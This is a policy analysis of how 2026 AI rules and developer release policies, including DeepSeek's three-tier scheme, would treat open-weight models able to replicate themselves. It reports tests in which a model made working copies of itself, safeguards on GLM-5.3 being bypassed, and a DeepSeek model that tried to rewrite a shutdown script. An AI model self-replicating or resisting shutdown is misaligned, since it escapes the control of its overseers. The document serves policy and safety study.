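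The other outright bans concern sensitive uses, including models trained on important national data and high-performance agents built for defence or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) and Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). Among foundation models, the draft targets the top-ranked ones, according to the headline of DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). The ministry also promises to take technologies off the list once they are no longer advanced. That makes sense for protecting a technological lead, but a dangerous model can still do harm after a better one comes out.

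### United Kingdom

The UK has no law that requires a developer to test a model, register it or obtain a licence before publishing its weights. In July 2024 the government promised legislation on the most powerful models, but Parliament hasn't passed any. AISI tests closed models by agreement with their developers, and it can test published models without permission. It has no power to delay or forbid a release. Its influence comes from the quality of its findings, which other governments and companies can act on.

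Ordinary criminal law applies. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is an offence to supply a program or data while believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. A prosecutor might be able to use this offence against a person who distributes a model retrained for attacks. It would be much harder to use against the developer of a general-purpose model, who could point to millions of legitimate users.

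### Which rules would catch a model that can replicate?

Qwen3.6-27B trails the frontier and runs on a single chip, but it made working copies of itself in a third of Palisade's runs. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text, so a model with 27 billion weights uses about 1.6 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Alibaba would have had to train it on about 62 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold, and on ten times as many to reach California's. Alibaba trained the earlier Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion, so Qwen3.6-27B is probably below the EU's threshold and almost certainly far below California's, although post-training and creating artificial training data would add something to the total.

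| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What triggers it | Would it cover Qwen3.6-27B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House review | voluntary | selection of certain closed frontier models | no |
| California's SB 53 | binding | more than 10²⁶ operations | almost certainly not |
| New York's RAISE Act | binding from January 2027 | more than 10²⁶ operations | almost certainly not |
| EU basic duties | binding | being a general-purpose model | yes, mainly for copyright and training data |
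| EU systemic-risk duties | binding | capabilities equal to the most advanced models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | probably only if the Commission designates it |
| China's registration | binding | technologies on the draft list | probably not, if the list covers only top-ranked models |
| China's export licences | proposed | technologies on the final list | probably not, for the same reason |
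| UK testing | voluntary | AISI's choice | AISI could test it, but Alibaba would have no duties |

Compute thresholds are useful because a developer knows in advance whether a model will cross them, but the compute needed for a given ability falls every year. If it falls sixfold a year, an ability that takes just enough compute to cross California's threshold today would drop below the EU's in about 15 months. A fixed threshold could therefore cover the first closed model that can replicate itself reliably but miss later open-weight models with the same ability.

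Rules based on capability could avoid this, but the existing ones mostly compare a model with the frontier. The EU looks for capabilities that match those of the most advanced models, and China intends to drop technologies from its rules once they are no longer advanced. An open-weight model that trails by six months can fall outside both rules even if it can do everything that made the leading model dangerous six months earlier. A rule that covered it would need a fixed standard, such as the ability to take over a defended server and install a working copy of itself there.

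The EU comes closest, because the Commission can designate a model for its impact as well as its capabilities, and autonomy is one of the criteria. The Commission would first have to learn of the problem, probably from tests that outsiders ran after the weights were public. The Act lets it ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but Alibaba could take down only its own copies of Qwen3.6-27B.

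## When do developers hold weights back?

In the best-known cases of 2025 and 2026, safety concerns delayed the release of a model's weights by a few weeks but didn't prevent it. Developers that keep their strongest models closed usually also have a commercial reason. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 went further by describing models whose weights the company would not publish. But its rules depend largely on what other developers have already released, so they loosen as rivals publish stronger models.

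### Delays before release

OpenAI has been holding weights back for safety since 2019. In February of that year it published only a small version of its language model GPT-2, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It released the full model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In July 2025 it postponed gpt-oss to run more safety tests, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that nobody can pull weights back once they are out. It released the weights about three and a half weeks later, by which time it had also finished its worst-case test. OpenAI's flagship models have stayed closed since GPT-3 in 2020.

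Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and held back the weights for about two weeks. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access and opened its API, and it published the full weights after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations.

Z.ai co-wrote that framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, so this is partly the company's own account. The framework doesn't name the partners or give their findings, so outsiders can't tell whether any result would have stopped the release. The weights came out in late August, and the two weeks had not made the downloaded model hard to misuse. Anthropic's researchers later used simple techniques to get past the safeguards Z.ai had trained into it in most attempts.

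Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in late July, days after CAISI and AISI found that the model could attack a small, weakly defended network. Neither institute could order a delay. Kimi K3 was also well behind the best closed models, so the finding gave Moonshot no obvious reason to wait unless it had set a fixed limit on how capable its open-weight models could be.

Meta has moved towards keeping its best models closed. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", and the following April it kept Muse Spark closed. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* defines catastrophic outcomes for hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. But Meta also had a commercial reason to keep Muse Spark closed. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company withheld a model for profit or for safety unless it publishes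 the test result that led to the decision.

观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent, instead of withholding weights, recently announced measures to reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models so that publishing the weights is less risky. If the measures worked, they would keep most of the benefits of an open release. However, post-training greatly improved GLM-5.3's hacking in about two months, so someone who is well equipped and buys practice tasks might be able to restore the ability that Alibaba or Tencent had removed.

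### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek's 12-page policy summary was online for only about a day. 观察者网 gave no reason for its removal, so it is unclear whether the policy is in force. ChinaTechNews describes the policy as the first Chinese one on frontier risks written specifically for open-weight release.

Under the policy, DeepSeek approves hosted access and publication separately, so a model that is safe enough to host may still be too dangerous to publish. The company compares each candidate with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models available through an API on four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A model can therefore be in a low tier for manipulation and a high one for hacking. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that the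 policy does not use an overall benchmark ranking.

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | below the strongest open-weight model | standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | at or above the strongest open-weight model but below the frontier | red-line analysis, safeguards and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | at or above the frontier | the same approval, and a red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin |

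In a red-line analysis, DeepSeek estimates how close a model's remaining risk comes to a red line, an outcome the company considers unacceptable. For L2 models, it prioritizes safeguards that still work after release and considers releasing the model in stages. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

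GLM-5.3, though not a DeepSeek model, shows how much the choice of test would matter. On CyberGym, which tests how well models find flaws, it scored slightly above the leading closed models, which would put it in L3. On ExploitBench, which tests how well they build attacks, it trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which would put it in L2. The weights would need a documented safety margin at L3 but not at L2. A cautious developer would use the highest tier that any relevant test supports.

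### Tests without filters

When DeepSeek tests a model for open release, it leaves out the filters that protect its hosted service. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) and TechNode both report that every model the company intends to publish must undergo this test, but *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (智东西, 2026) lists it only among the conditions for L2. If 智东西's reading is right, DeepSeek could openly release an L1 model without this test.

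Removing the filters is a sensible minimum, but it leaves the model's trained refusals in place. None of these accounts mentions retraining the model to bring out its full abilities, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues argue for a higher standard, under which developers would judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could make it do with further training. They also cite evidence that the difference between a model's dangerous abilities with and without safeguards grows with model size.

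The testers ask what a model can do, whether it tends to do those things, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. Knowing a model's tendencies is less useful for a published model than for a hosted one, because anyone who retrains the weights may change those tendencies.

### Who decides?

An ethics committee of at least seven people must approve any open release at L2 or above. Its members come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of the teams that release them. But the committee that makes the final decision includes people responsible for the product.

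DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no numerical limits. It promises that each model card will name the risks it evaluated, summarise the results and explain the decision to publish. It does not commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin, so an outsider could learn that DeepSeek had found a margin for an L3 model, but not how large it was or how the company had measured it.

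Other developers' policies have gaps too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 0% for identifying unknown risks, because it describes no way to find them before release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. Some of DeepSeek's later steps are more encouraging. 智东西 reports that the company itself commissioned Concordia AI's November evaluation, which included the unflattering finding that DeepSeek's model tried to rewrite a shutdown script.

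### The moving baseline

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 on some dangerous task. A new DeepSeek model that scores 39 is in L1, so the company can publish it after a standard evaluation. Another developer then publishes a model that scores 55. DeepSeek's next model scores 54 and is also in L1, although it scores 15 points higher than the last one and defenders may have done nothing in the meantime. Without the other developer's release, the same model would have needed a red-line analysis and the committee's approval.

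Something similar happened in August 2026, when GLM-5.3 raised the best known ExploitBench score for an open-weight model from Kimi K3's 32% to more than 50%. If DeepSeek's policy had existed then, a model scoring 45% would have been in L2 at the start of the month and, judged by that test, in L1 at the end.

Releases under L1 can't raise the baseline. If every developer published only models weaker than the best one already available, the best score would stay at 40. It rises when a developer releases a stronger model under L2 or L3, or without any such policy. How strict L1 is therefore depends on the least cautious developer able to build a strong model.

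The L3 boundary also moves. A model that scores 65 is in L3 while the best closed model scores 60, but drops to L2 when a closed model reaches 70. Since open-weight models have usually trailed closed ones by several months, few would be in L3 for long, and most would never have to meet DeepSeek's strictest condition.

A release rule that only compares a model's score with those of models already available can miss the added danger of a smaller model. The main defence of such a rule is that it tracks marginal risk, because an attacker who can already download a model that scores 55 gains little from one that scores 54. This is a fair point about a criminal who will simply choose the best tool. But the model that scores 55 might need 18 data-centre chips while the one that scores 54 runs on a single gaming card, which would make the smaller model far more dangerous for self-replication.

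Tse and colleagues warn that minor increases in risk across successive releases can compound into a large one, even when each release looks acceptable. For example, a series of models scoring 40, 43, 46, 49, 52 and 55 gains 15 points in total but only three at a time. DeepSeek seems to have considered this, because 智东西 reports that the company records each model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. But it requires a red-line analysis only from L2 up. DeepSeek's models could keep getting more capable without the company ever comparing them with a fixed limit, as long as each one stayed just behind its rivals.

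An absolute red line at 50, applied in every tier, would block the release of the model that scores 54, whatever other developers had published. The drawback is that DeepSeek might then withhold a useful model even though people can already download a slightly more dangerous one. Developers could reduce this problem by allowing explicit exceptions for models that add no danger beyond what is already available, and publishing the reasons. Even with exceptions, someone would have to notice and explain the first release that crossed the line.

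A fixed limit can still change over time. Tse and colleagues base theirs partly on society's resilience, so an ability that is unacceptable in a poorly defended society can be acceptable in a well-defended one. On that view, a developer could raise the limit for hacking after people had repaired their systems, but a competitor's release would not be a reason to raise it.

### Replication in company policies

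DeepSeek bases its red lines on a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework defines red lines by where a model runs, who or what could cause the harm, and which abilities make the harm possible. DeepSeek counts self-replication as part of loss of control.

Tse and colleagues adapt that framework to open-weight models but leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. They say they will add it if future evidence supports doing so. Publication does remove two obstacles to escape, though they may be right that it doesn't make a model more inclined to try. The agent no longer has to steal its weights, and no single company can switch off all the copies.

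Some American companies set explicit thresholds for replication and later dropped them. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required stronger safeguards, including better protection against theft of the weights, for any model that succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to autonomous replication. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this threshold with a "checkpoint" for general autonomy, based on software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it more and speed up preparations, but the safeguards would not apply automatically. Anthropic now treated this level of autonomy as an early sign of more dangerous abilities, especially in AI research, for which it added a separate threshold.

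Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026. The new version covers automated research and high-stakes sabotage by AI systems, but has no separate threshold for replication.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, included replication in a category called model autonomy. A model that could survive and replicate outside the laboratory with some human instruction would have counted as "high" risk, and OpenAI said it would not deploy a model that stayed at that level after safeguards. In April 2025, the second version moved "autonomous replication and adaptation" to a list of research categories, which have no such thresholds. The categories OpenAI still tracks closely are biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement.

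OpenAI tracks a danger only if the harm is plausible, measurable and severe, and people cannot already cause it without frontier AI. It also asks whether the harm would be instantaneous or impossible to remedy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reproduces most of these criteria. OpenAI explained that its research categories either needed more study before it could measure them rigorously or mattered mainly because they could weaken other safeguards.

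The argument about measurement is weaker now than in April 2025, when AISI had just published *RepliBench*, because Palisade and Anthropic have since tested the whole process from break-in to working copy. The argument about severity has held up better. Copies that only rent chips and pay their bills do little damage, so the harm depends on what the copies do and whether people can stop them.

Dropping the threshold also matters less for a closed developer, because protecting its weights from theft covers much of the risk, and an open-weight developer lacks that protection. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies and finds that protecting weights from unauthorised people is a shared element. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba are not among the twelve. OpenAI did publish weights under its second framework, and its worst-case test of gpt-oss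 covered biology and hacking but not replication.

Google DeepMind made a similar change. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for models that could acquire resources and use them to run additional copies of themselves on rented hardware, but the company removed it in the next version. The threshold's wording is still useful because it describes an outcome that doesn't depend on any other model.

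### What would a limit on replication have to specify?

A usable limit would have to specify which version of the model the developer tests and describe the targets. For an open release, the developer should test a version that no longer refuses, has had further training for the task and runs in a good harness. Palisade's targets were too easy for its success rates to become the standard. A more realistic test would make the agent find suitable machines itself and get past ordinary security software.

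The developer would then have to choose what to count. The number of copies shrinks when *np* is below 1, where *n* is the number of machines each copy can try and *p* is its chance of success on each. With a safety factor of two, the rule would be

*np* < 0.5.

If a copy gets four attempts, *p* must be below 12.5%. Qwen3.6-27B's 33% in Palisade's test would be far too high, although the model would probably do worse against defended machines.

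The number of test runs matters too. A model that succeeds 12.5% of the time still fails ten runs in a row about a quarter of the time, so ten failures are only weak evidence that the true rate is lower. To be 95% confident that it is below 12.5%, a developer would need 23 failures in a row, because 0.875²³ is just under 0.05. If each copy could try 40 poorly defended machines, the limit would fall to 1.25% and the developer would need 239 failures in a row.

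*n* depends on the outside world, and nobody has measured it well. It is the part of the rule that should change over time. If cloud companies showed in exercises that they could stop a copy after two attempts, the limit on *p* could rise to 25%. A small model that runs on household devices would need a stricter limit than one that needs a cluster of data-centre chips, because it could try many more machines, whose owners are less likely to notice.
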